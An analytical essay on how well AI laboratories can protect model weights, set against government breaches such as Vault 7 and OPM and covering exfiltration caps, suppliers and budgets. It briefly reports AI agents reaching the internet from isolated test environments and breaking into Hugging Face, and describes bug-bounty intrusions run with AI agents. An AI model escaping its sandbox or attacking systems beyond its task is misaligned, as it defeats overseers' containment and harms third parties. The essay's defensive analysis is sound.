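The best documented case is the Vault 7 leak of the CIA's hacking tools. According to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020), the Justice Department released part of the agency's internal investigation in court filings and gave it, in redacted form, to Senator Ron Wyden. Wyden attached it to a letter arguing that it had been a mistake to exempt intelligence agencies from the basic security rules for the rest of the government.

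The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that an employee stole between 180 GB and 34 TB of data in the spring of 2016. The low estimate is smaller than a 4-bit copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model, while the high estimate equals seventeen 2 TB files. The theft therefore may or may not have been as large as a frontier model, and citing only the 34 TB figure is misleading.

The range is so wide, and nobody stopped the theft, because the data was on a software development network where the CIA did not monitor what users did and kept poor records of server activity. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. It learned of the loss a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force said that if the thief had passed the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not have known.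 In effect *p* was close to zero, and without monitoring a thief's risk does not rise with the amount taken, even at 34 TB.

The same report also contains some of the best evidence that size does protect data from theft. The network held a "Gold folder" with the final versions of the tools and their source code, several terabytes in total. The agency's task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder. It gave three reasons: WikiLeaks had published material from another store even though the versions in the Gold folder were newer and easier to use, the folder was better protected, and its size "made it harder to export". The effect of size can't be separated from that of the better protection, but the thief seems to have left the most useful collection behind despite being able to move freely around an unmonitored network.

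The second case has a much weaker source, a remark in a speech rather than the findings of an investigation. Route Fifty's *Chinese seek military ID info* (2006) reported that Major General William Lord, a senior Air Force technology officer, told a conference in 2006 that China had downloaded "10 to 20 terabytes" from NIPRNet, the American military's unclassified network. The figure comes without a time period or an explanation of how it was calculated.

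The 10 TB may also have been taken in many separate operations. If the downloads took a year, they averaged 2.5 to 5 Mbit/s across a network that served the whole military. Intruders could reach 10 TB by taking 100 MB, the size of a few large presentations, from each of 100,000 computers. This is only a guess about what happened, but it would explain why nobody stopped the downloads, since outsiders were probing the Pentagon's networks some 3 million times a day, according to the same article.

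The third case is the F-35 fighter, also called the Joint Strike Fighter. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009) attributes the claim to current and former officials the *Journal* did not name. Defense One's *Joint Strike Fighter data stolen in Pentagon cyber attack* (2009) summarised the same story but said the amount was not known. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Pentagon spokesman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns". An official statement denied the loss of classified information but, as Fox News' *Official* pointed out, did not specifically deny a breach of unclassified data.

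The officials may not have known the amount themselves. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* explains that the intruders' software encrypted the data as it left, so investigators could not tell exactly what had been taken. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its volume, so a count of outgoing bytes would still have shown how much left. But Discover's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project* reports that the intruders came in through the networks of several contractors, and a count at the Pentagon's own exits would have missed data that left from a contractor.

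Computerworld's *Hackers break into Pentagon fighter jet project* noted that nobody had explained how terabytes could leave before anyone noticed, since a single terabyte could take weeks to send over a home broadband line. The likely explanation is that the intruders had plenty of time, having been inside since at least 2007. If the "several" terabytes were five and the copying went on for two years, the average speed was about 0.6 Mbit/s, slower than the strictest cap in the tables above. At that speed, a 2 TB file would take under ten months to copy.

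All three cases are evidence against the idea that terabytes are too big to steal. They are much weaker evidence about caps, because nothing public suggests that any of these attackers got past a working one. In the F-35 case, the attackers failed to reach the most sensitive systems, such as flight controls and sensors, because those computers were not connected to the internet. That supports isolation, which both Anthropic and the SL5 draft lean toward.

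### Few copies and few exits

A laboratory starts from a better position than the military did in the second and third cases. NIPRNet connected offices and bases worldwide, and the F-35 data was spread across companies that the Pentagon did not run. A laboratory can list the server clusters that hold its weights and cap the data leaving each one.

The servers that run a model for customers also provide a good baseline because their traffic is unusually regular, with text coming in and text going out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 processors serving a model of 671 billion parameters needs to exchange only about 1.4 MB a second with the outside world. They assume that each processor handles 10,000 tokens a second, which is at the high end of current performance, and that each token takes up two bytes. If traffic were capped at that rate, a thief would need about 16 days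 to send out a 2 TB file, even using the full allowance. An office network has no such limit, since an employee may have a good reason to send a large video at any time.

Research clusters are harder to restrict. Researchers write new programs every day, and many popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights, which RAND's restricted interfaces do not allow. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected laboratories to move them back into data centres. A cap on data leaving a data centre does not protect copies stored elsewhere.

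In the CIA case, the development network was separate from the agency's main one and kept its valuable data in a few known places, so in this respect it resembled a laboratory's weight servers more than NIPRNet. The agency lost the data because it did not monitor the network, although the layout would have made monitoring easy. Laboratories have had trouble with isolation too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had reached the internet from test environments meant to be isolated, though neither company is known to have kept weights in those environments.

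A laboratory that keeps its weights in a few clusters, measures the data leaving them and caps the transfer rate is much more able to catch a large theft than any of the three victims was. If it keeps the weights in a few clusters but neither measures nor caps the outgoing data, it is in roughly the same position as the CIA in 2016.

### Legitimate traffic and storage media

The obvious objection to traffic caps is that laboratories have legitimate reasons to move terabytes of data. They send complete copies of a new model to every data centre that will serve it, including those of cloud partners, and they may train one model across several sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin met this problem on a small scale when loading a model onto the processors exceeded their limit of 1 MB a second, although its traffic stayed well under the limit once it was running.

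RAND proposes treating each full copy of the weights as a special event. Each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the laboratory monitors and records the copying. A planned transfer has a known size, destination and date, so the security team can make an exception for it without raising the cap for everything else. Thiergart and colleagues allow no such exception, so their design relies on encrypted storage devices for large transfers.

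This works for a file that moves once every few months, but it is much harder for training across several sites, where the machines constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention a workaround in which sites would exchange updates once a day by physical delivery, but call it speculative. A laboratory that depends on several sites to train its largest models would have to sacrifice a lot to adopt a strict cap.

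Cloud partners add another difficulty because the laboratory does not run their networks. In its 2025 report, Anthropic tells partners to adopt security controls equivalent to its own, such as audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. The listed controls do not include a limit on egress bandwidth, though the list may be incomplete. If a partner had no such limit, its copy of the weights would be a weak point however strict Anthropic's own limit was.

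Customers are the other source of heavy traffic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 0.6 TB a day. A company-wide cap on outbound traffic that allowed this much would also let a 2 TB file out in a little over three days. The volume has presumably grown a great deal since then.

A thief cannot use the whole allowance, though, because customers are already using most of it. If the thief crowded them out, they would complain within minutes. What matters is the gap between the cap and normal traffic:

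transfer time = size ÷ (cap − normal traffic)

Suppose normal traffic is 0.6 TB a day and the company caps it at 0.9 TB to allow for busy periods. A thief can then take 0.3 TB a day, so a 2 TB file takes almost a week. If the same traffic and total allowance are split equally among ten sites, each with its own cap, a thief confined to one site needs 67 days. RAND's tenfold safety margin for smaller copies reduces those times to 16 hours and about a week. Separate caps for each cluster therefore slow such a thief much more than a single company-wide cap. But usage varies during the day, so a fixed cap leaves a thief more room at night than these averages imply.

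*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses very well, while weights generally do not. If a laboratory compressed its models' answers to a fifth of their size before they left the protected servers, it could lower its cap on outbound data to a fifth without slowing service to customers, and stealing the weights would take five times as long.

The same paper sketches a more drastic design, in which a laboratory's strongest model never writes to customers. A weaker model writes the text and questions the stronger one, whose replies are limited to a few bits. The cap on the strong model's output could then be extremely low. It is unclear how much of the strong model's ability would reach customers, and the paper acknowledges that strict limits can harm legitimate users.

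The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely damage it. They may partly have had different systems in mind. A limit of 400 KB an hour is plausible for a research server from which a few people need short results, but far too low for a public chatbot. Supporters of limits have yet to publish one that is both strict and tolerable for a service with many millions of users.

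Limits on network traffic do not stop an insider who carries the data out on storage media. This is one reason RAND's SL4 benchmark bans unauthorised devices near the machines that hold the weights. The CIA had no effective controls on removable media, so it could have lost its tools even with a perfect alarm on every outgoing connection.

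## Old systems, network size and the number of ways in

Caps and alarms on outgoing data matter only once an intruder is inside. A laboratory can have modern systems and a small network but still have a large attack surface, which gives intruders many ways in. People who think laboratories can keep intruders out usually reason that these are young companies with modern computers, while government departments run enormous networks full of obsolete ones. That reasoning confuses the age of the systems and the size of the network with the attack surface.

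### Age, size and attack surface

Legacy systems get harder to maintain as their makers stop issuing fixes and the people who understood them retire. But old software can become safer if it is still maintained. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked security flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system, over seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code slowly declined. A company that rewrites its software every week keeps adding code that nobody has had years to check.

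The larger a network is, the harder it is to know what is on it. A security team cannot fix a server it has forgotten about, and it is likely to forget more as the number of offices, accounts and machines grows.

The attack surface grows with the size of the network, but every supplier, connected app and AI agent with a login also adds a possible way in. A company of fifty people may rely on a hundred outside services, each with some access to its data.

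Suppose a network has *n* ways in, and each has an independent probability *p* of being open to an attacker at a given moment. The chance that at least one is open is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 ways in and a 0.1% chance that each is open, the chance that at least one is open is 63%. It is also 63% with 100 ways in and a 1% chance for each. Neglect raises *p*, while size and suppliers raise *n*, so a small, badly kept network can be as exposed as a well-kept one with ten times as many ways in. The formula leaves out where each way in leads. Someone who breaks into a company's public forum may not be able to reach anything valuable from there.

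### The theft of OPM's records

The OPM breach is the standard example of an agency hacked because its computers were old. The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year of interviews and demands for documents. Krebs on Security (2016) and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) give the timeline of the breach.

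| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Attackers gain access to OPM's network |
| 20 March 2014 | US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, tells OPM that data is leaving its network. The stolen files include manuals that describe its systems |
| 7 May 2014 | A second intruder logs in with a credential from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, and installs a backdoor |
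| 27 May 2014 | OPM expels the first intruder in an operation it calls the "Big Bang", but the second stays |
| July and August 2014 | The second intruder copies background-investigation files on 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Intruders take 4.2 million personnel records from a connected Interior Department data centre |
| 26 March 2015 | Intruders start to take the fingerprints of 5.6 million people |
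| 15 April 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of the second intruder |

OPM watched the first intruder for two months to learn what the intruder was after, and acted only when the intruder came close to the background files. The agency assumed that nobody else was in its network, but a second intruder was there for 343 days before OPM noticed.

OPM did not record traffic in and out of the system that held those files until March 2014, so investigators know almost nothing about the first 17 months of the intrusion. The committee concluded that the country will never know for certain everything the intruders took. It linked the thefts to two hacker groups that security companies have tied to China, though its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, would not name a country.

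OPM also let 99% of its users log in with only a password, according to Nextgov. Federal rules had long required two-factor login, which adds a card or code to the password.

OPM's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, had warned since at least 2005 that its systems were vulnerable. The OPM Office of the Inspector General (2014) carried out one of its audits at headquarters from April to September 2014, during which time the second intruder copied the background files. The auditors noted some improvements but also found that some old problems had returned. The audit checked whether OPM followed the rules, and that kind of audit can easily miss an intruder.

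Auditors also found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal approval a system needs before it goes into use. A year later, after the breach had become public, 23 systems lacked one. OPM still had no complete list of its servers, databases and network devices, according to an audit summary that the blogger Dissent (2015) published in *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain*.

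### Old technology or bad management

The committee's staff called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". Chaffetz had put more weight on technology a year earlier. At a hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), he said that about 80% of the agency's IT spending since 2008 had gone to legacy systems. He also entered into the record a 1963 newspaper article about COBOL, a programming language OPM still used. An outside report covered by CU Times (2015) also blamed 1970s-era mainframe programs, as well as the lack of multifactor login.

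Katherine Archuleta, then OPM's director, told Congress in June 2015 that some of the agency's systems were too old to encrypt their data. But Andy Ozment, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had valid credentials. Encrypted systems decrypt files for anyone who logs in with the credentials of an authorised user.

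Two-factor login did not require new machines. OPM listed it first among 23 security improvements made under Archuleta, and started with staff who had privileged access to its systems. By June 2016 the agency had extended it to all users, while still paying to run its legacy systems. The committee believed that adopting this control earlier could have considerably delayed or limited the theft, though it might not have stopped it. OPM adopted two-factor login for remote access in early 2015, yet the intruder still took the fingerprint data in late March. Either the change came too late or the intruder's backdoor worked without a login.

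The age of OPM's systems still made things worse. Duo Security's *What Really Happened in the OPM Breach* quotes the committee's description of an "insecurely architected" network with a lot of legacy infrastructure, and the committee's recommendations included modernising such systems across the government. Replacing old systems was also risky, because OPM started the work without fully understanding what it already had, and the inspector general warned that the agency might become less secure in the meantime. eWeek's *Inspector Finds Efforts to Assess, Fix OPM Data Breach in Disarray* quotes him as seeing a "high risk" that the project would fail to provide a secure environment.

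Management therefore looks like a larger cause than the 1960s programming language, so the case is more relevant to laboratories than it may first seem. A company founded in 2021 has no COBOL mainframes, but it can still ignore warnings, lose track of its servers or let people log in with only a password.

The committee's Democrats thought the Republican staff had blamed the wrong people, and Elijah Cummings, their senior member, released a rebuttal the same day. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) describes a well-planned campaign by a sophisticated adversary against both OPM and its contractors. The Democrats considered the security rules for contractors inadequate. They also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, who had resigned that February after Chaffetz repeatedly called for her removal. They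 said that nobody, including the intelligence agencies, had spotted the intruders until OPM did so with tools Seymour had deployed.

Both sides had political motives, since Republicans were judging a Democratic administration two months before an election. Their accounts of the central facts are compatible. The credential came from a contractor and worked because OPM accepted a password alone. The defence of Seymour's tools is fair but limited, because they found the intruder only after the files were stolen. The point about contractors applies best to laboratories.

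### Breaches through modern suppliers

In the SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Treasury breaches, the attackers got in through a failure at a technology company, so the age of the government's own computers was not the cause.

Russian intruders got into the system that SolarWinds, a company with revenue of about a billion dollars a year, used to build its updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version in 2020, and they were exposed because they had updated promptly. The attackers followed up on only a small share of these customers, including about 100 companies by the White House's count.

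One of the companies was FireEye, a leading security firm. Few organisations knew more about intruders, but hackers still breached it and stole the hacking tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye uncovered the whole operation after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

Microsoft was another victim, and the intruders viewed some of its source code. The company said this did not raise its risk, because it already lets staff read code across the business and does not rely on secret code to keep its products safe. A laboratory would find it harder to say the same, because its training code is one of the things a rival would most want.

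In 2023 Storm-0558 stole e-mail through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, published its findings on the theft in April 2024. The hackers used a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired in 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped after the process contributed to a large outage. A second flaw let the key, which was intended for personal accounts, also open business and government accounts. The hackers reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

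The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still could not say how the attackers had got the key. The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did because it had paid for more detailed logs and its staff had written their own alert. The board also found that other large cloud companies protected their keys in ways Microsoft did not, so its findings are stronger evidence about Microsoft than about cloud computing in general. They also show that an advanced computing platform can depend on old parts, since part of Microsoft's relied on a seven-year-old key that nobody had replaced.

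In 2024, attackers reached the Treasury through two suppliers. BeyondTrust reported that they first exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application. This let them into part of BeyondTrust's cloud account, where they obtained a key to its support service. They used the key against 17 customers. Treasury learned of the intrusion from BeyondTrust on 8 December. The department could not have fixed the first flaw by changing anything on its own computers.

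New systems avoid the weaknesses of old, neglected ones, but they usually depend on more outside companies. The suppliers' money did not prevent any of these failures.

### How large the networks are

Official figures for network size are scarce and measure different things. In 2011 the Department of Defense said it operated more than 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. OPM had about 5,000 employees and 47 major systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and neither publishes a count of its devices.

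The two companies clearly have less to defend than the Pentagon, but it is doubtful that they have less than OPM did, and OPM was breached despite its modest size. The argument from size hardly applies to Google DeepMind, because it belongs to Alphabet, which had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024. Google may separate its weights from the rest of the company very well, but that protection would come from good design rather than small size.

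Laboratories also have a great many machines. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million AI processors in service by the end of the year. These are easier to manage than a million office computers because large groups are identical and run the same software. A security team can fix a whole group at once, but a flaw in the software is also present on every machine in the group.

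The concentration of a laboratory's main asset, its model weights, is a better reason than its small network to think it is easier to defend. A laboratory does not have to protect every laptop equally if none of them can reach the weights. Three intrusions give some evidence of how well separating the weights from other systems works.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In the first break-in, an unidentified hacker got into OpenAI in 2023. In 2026, security researchers broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic under programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Hacktron AI, a security start-up, entered OpenAI in July. Cathedral Systems, founded by former staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, reported its break-in at Anthropic at the start of October.

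| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Not public | Outdated component in outside forum software, then a flaw in OpenAI's shared login system | Flaws in outside business software |
| Effort | Unknown | Under three days and less than $3,000 of AI use | Under 12 hours of work by AI agents, after several days of failed attempts |
| Reached | Slack messages, including details about GPT-4 | Employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and the main code repository | Sales, personnel and IT systems, meeting transcripts, pay data and Slack messages about models |
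| Not reached or not taken | Anything beyond company-wide Slack channels, according to OpenAI | Researchers say they downloaded no code, and OpenAI says the repository holds no weights | Code, weights and customers' conversations, according to Anthropic |

Although OpenAI is a young company, Hacktron got in through outdated software, a weakness that would have been familiar to OPM's auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, contained an outdated image-handling component. OpenAI thanked the researchers and fixed the problem within 14 hours. It paid them $6,500, but only for the login flaw, because the forum was outside its reward programme, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). Companies often exclude outside software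 from such programmes, but here the forum gave access to employees' accounts and, through them, to the company's code.

The researchers left a harmless proposed change in OpenAI's repository as proof and say they then stopped, so nobody knows how much further a hostile intruder could have gone. A proposed change normally takes effect only after a colleague approves it, so being able to submit one falls well short of controlling the code.

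Hacktron did much of the hard work with a version of Claude Opus 5 that had relaxed restrictions for authorised security research, after attempts with the earlier Opus 4.8 had failed. The start-up argues that complicated code no longer protects ordinary companies, because a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. It sells security services, so it has a reason to say this, but the low cost and the older model's failure support the claim. If attackers can find and use flaws more cheaply, *p* rises for every way in, at both agencies and laboratories.

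Accounts of the Anthropic case differ on why the first attempts failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that human researchers tried for a few days without success and that AI agents then found a way. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a *Washington Post* report, Anthropic said the researchers had first attacked its own software and only later turned to other companies' tools. Anthropic's account implies that its own defences held and its suppliers' did not, but TechRadar's leaves open that the agents were simply better than the people. The researchers could have switched to AI agents and to other companies' tools at the same time, so the failed attempts are weak evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure.

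Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers had fixed them. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government, so each side has an interest in its own version. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

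If Anthropic's account is right, it noticed an intruder far sooner than OPM did. No one has publicly reported that the intruders reached the model weights in any of the three cases. This is mildly encouraging evidence that separating the weights from other systems works, but it comes mostly from the companies themselves, and none of these intruders is known to have been after the weights.

The result is worse for algorithmic insights, which attackers can steal without transferring much data. Staff messages can contain such insights, and outsiders read staff discussions of the companies' models on Slack in 2023 and again in 2026. After the 2023 intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

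### Code, internal access and AI agents

An intruder with one employee's account can read whatever that employee can read. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, for a story in The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

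OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the weights. The two accounts are compatible. Hacktron reached the main repository, among other things, and a competitor could learn a good deal from it even without the most sensitive details.

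Broad access within the AI laboratories is meant to help them attract staff and spread ideas. Many researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture. An agency that handles classified material, by default, shows people only what they need. OPM's network was also too open on the inside, but not for the sake of research.

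Reuters' sources added that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, including the closed environments ("sandboxes") in which researchers test new models, and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a plan that includes tighter limits on network access across research, better confinement of running programs and regular automated security tests (OpenAI, 2026).

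Fast-changing code can also leak without an attacker. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how Anthropic exposed about 3,000 files in March 2026 and, separately, published code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. These leaks are evidence of hurried work more than of weak defences, but the exposed material is as useful to a rival as if it had been stolen.

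AI agents give attackers a way in that OPM never had to consider. A coding agent is useful only if it can read and change its user's code, so staff connect it to the repository. An attacker who takes over the user's account can then reach the repository through the agent. This is roughly what happened in the Hacktron case, where the researchers reached the repository through an employee's Codex account. A laboratory can limit each agent to the files it needs for a task, but every limit makes the agent less useful, and laboratory staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone.

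### Weights on other companies' servers

OPM's contractors held some of its data and a few of its passwords, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run complete copies of Anthropic's models in their own data centres to offer Claude. An attacker could therefore steal the weights by breaching whichever of the three is least secure.

In November 2025, people argued publicly about whether Anthropic's security commitments covered those companies. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to protect models at its ASL-3 tier against corporate espionage teams. He argued that a senior executive at a cloud company could order such a team to take the weights from machines in the company's own buildings, and that with unlimited physical access the team would probably succeed. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He thought an attempt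 was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including those of cloud partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead said the scenario fell outside the policy, because an update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", and he read "insider" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access.

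The disagreement then came to depend on what "sophisticated insider" meant. The policy described such a person as someone with access to systems that process the weights, which could include many people who work in a partner's data centres. Karnofsky said he had understood the term to mean people authorised to access the weights, a much smaller group. Habryka replied that on this narrower reading most data-centre managers are not insiders, so the policy does promise protection against them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find the weights quite difficult to take, but said he was not confident.

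Another participant defended the cloud companies on technical grounds. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can access a customer's data, and NCC Group, a security company, found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Being next to a machine does not give someone access to its data. Habryka countered that attackers with physical possession of hardware have a long record of success. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections a data centre would need against such attackers, which he took as a sign that current protections fall short.

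Both technical points are plausible. Good cloud servers probably stop a single curious technician, but they are much less certain to stop a skilled team that has time alone with the hardware. Habryka was right that the wording left too much open, because a commitment is hard to rely on if its author's own staff interpret its key term in a way that doesn't match the text.

A state could exploit the same weakness by recruiting someone at a host or breaking into the host's systems, which matters more here than the scenario of a treacherous American executive. Microsoft, whose security culture the review board had criticised in 2024, began hosting Claude in the month of the dispute. Each additional host adds risk. If each of three hosts had a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one lost them would be 14%. Anthropic could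 reduce that risk by keeping its most capable models with a single host, but it would then have fewer processors to run them on and reach fewer customers.

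## Money, authority and competing priorities

Anthropic can probably afford the sales it would lose by keeping its best models with a single host, so whether it does so depends mostly on how much inconvenience it will accept. The word "resources" tends to obscure this because it can mean the money an organisation has, the money it spends on security, or its power to impose rules that staff and customers dislike. A laboratory can have a great deal of money but spend relatively little of it on security and have limited power to impose such rules.

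### Budgets

At a hearing in June 2015, Jason Chaffetz told the House Oversight Committee that OPM had spent about $577 million on IT since 2008, or roughly $80 million a year. Roughly 80% went to legacy systems, which left about $16 million a year for everything else, including new defences. By his count, federal IT spending over the same period was $529 billion, so OPM's share was about a thousandth. Chaffetz did not think a lack of money explained the breach, and said it often felt as if "one good trip to Best Buy", an electronics chain, would help solve the problem.

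Those figures cover all IT, of which security is only a part. For fiscal year 2025, the White House requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies, and the Pentagon asked for about $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities, including offensive operations. But a small agency like OPM gets only a tiny share of such sums, and it cannot raise more without Congress.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, and the filing gives the best view of a laboratory's finances. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by its rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million.

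At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a filing quoted on the blog thezvi. Six months earlier the total was $20.28 billion, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports. Much of the money already has a purpose, because Anthropic has signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Even so, it can afford almost any security product on the market.

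No frontier laboratory appears to have published its security budget. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security, but the story, published in The Indian Express, gives no figure. The comparison with agencies must therefore use what laboratories could spend rather than what they do spend.

### Spending per system

A security budget goes further when there is less to protect. Laboratories can spend heavily on each system they defend because they have a lot of money and relatively few offices, networks and staff.

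Nobody publishes comparable counts of systems, so the table uses staff numbers as a rough substitute. OPM and Anthropic have about the same number of staff.

| | OPM, 2008 to 2015 | Anthropic, year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 5,000 | About 5,300 |
| Annual money | $80 million spent on all IT | $35 billion in revenue |
| Per employee | $16,000 on all IT, or $3,200 without legacy systems | $66,000, if 1% of revenue went to security |

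The 1% is a deliberately modest assumption. It comes to $350 million a year, more than four times what OPM spent on all its technology. Inflation since 2015 and the high pay of engineers in San Francisco narrow the gap, but a large gap remains.

However, the ratio leaves out the attacker. A state that wants one file concentrates its effort on the systems that could lead to it. RAND's highest category of attack, OC5, involves up to $1 billion over several years. A laboratory that spent $350 million a year for three years would roughly match that sum, but it would have to defend every route to the weights against an attacker who needs only one.

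It also leaves out systems owned by others, such as the cloud companies that host Anthropic's weights. Agencies, too, receive help that doesn't appear in their budgets. For example, OPM did not pay US-CERT for the 2014 warning that data was leaving OPM's network.

Spending is a poor measure of protection. A laboratory has few old machines to spend money on, but it could just as easily buy tools that nobody has time to configure.

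### Powers that companies lack

Some of the government's advantages are not for sale.

| | Federal government | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Runs separate networks and guarded rooms for secret material | Can isolate their own networks, but newer companies may have no rooms approved for classified information |
| Counterintelligence | The FBI can investigate suspected spies and ask a court for permission to tap their phones | Can monitor their own systems and premises, then call the FBI |
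| Legal force behind rules | Can prosecute people who leak classified information | Can dismiss or sue staff, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a trade-secrets case |
| Signals intelligence | The NSA intercepts foreign communications and may learn of an operation before it reaches the victim | Depend on what the government chooses to tell them |

The last row may matter most, because a laboratory that knew which state was preparing to attack it, and how, could concentrate its defences. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), recommends that the government consider giving higher priority to threats to AI laboratories in its intelligence collection. It also suggests giving some laboratory staff security clearances, or writing "tearlines", versions of secret reports that leave out how the government obtained the information.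 Clearances allow franker discussion, but cleared staff cannot share what they learn with most of their colleagues.

Existing government help has not always been useful. Interviewees told the RAND team that government information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. One industry expert said officials shared too much technical detail that companies could find for themselves, and too few assessments to help executives decide how much to invest.

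Government red teams, which attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, are another form of help. Some use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular states. The red team at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent nearly 200 days testing one civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. The government already offers such tests free to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending them to laboratories. But the teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in early 2025. Laboratories may also hesitate to let officials attack their networks.

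These powers gave the breached agencies limited protection. They belong to the government as a whole, and OPM had little use of them on its unclassified network. US-CERT's warning came some 20 months after the first intruder got in. The CIA had all four advantages and still learned of its loss from WikiLeaks. The law did not help much either, since OPM went for years without the two-factor login that federal rules required. A laboratory without these powers is therefore not much worse off than OPM was, but it falls well short of what an organisation would need to withstand a state's top-priority operation.

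### Ways for the government to help or compel

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and held 17 interviews in early 2025. They set out four options for AI developers and rated each one.

| Option | Who it would cover | Security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
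| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that want help | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgements. The team had too little public data on security at regulated companies to tell which kind of regime works best, spoke to few current laboratory employees, and did not estimate the cost of any option. Even the mandatory standards would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4. Only the strictest tier of the federal authorisation scheme, for models that handle secret data, requires the equivalent of SL5.

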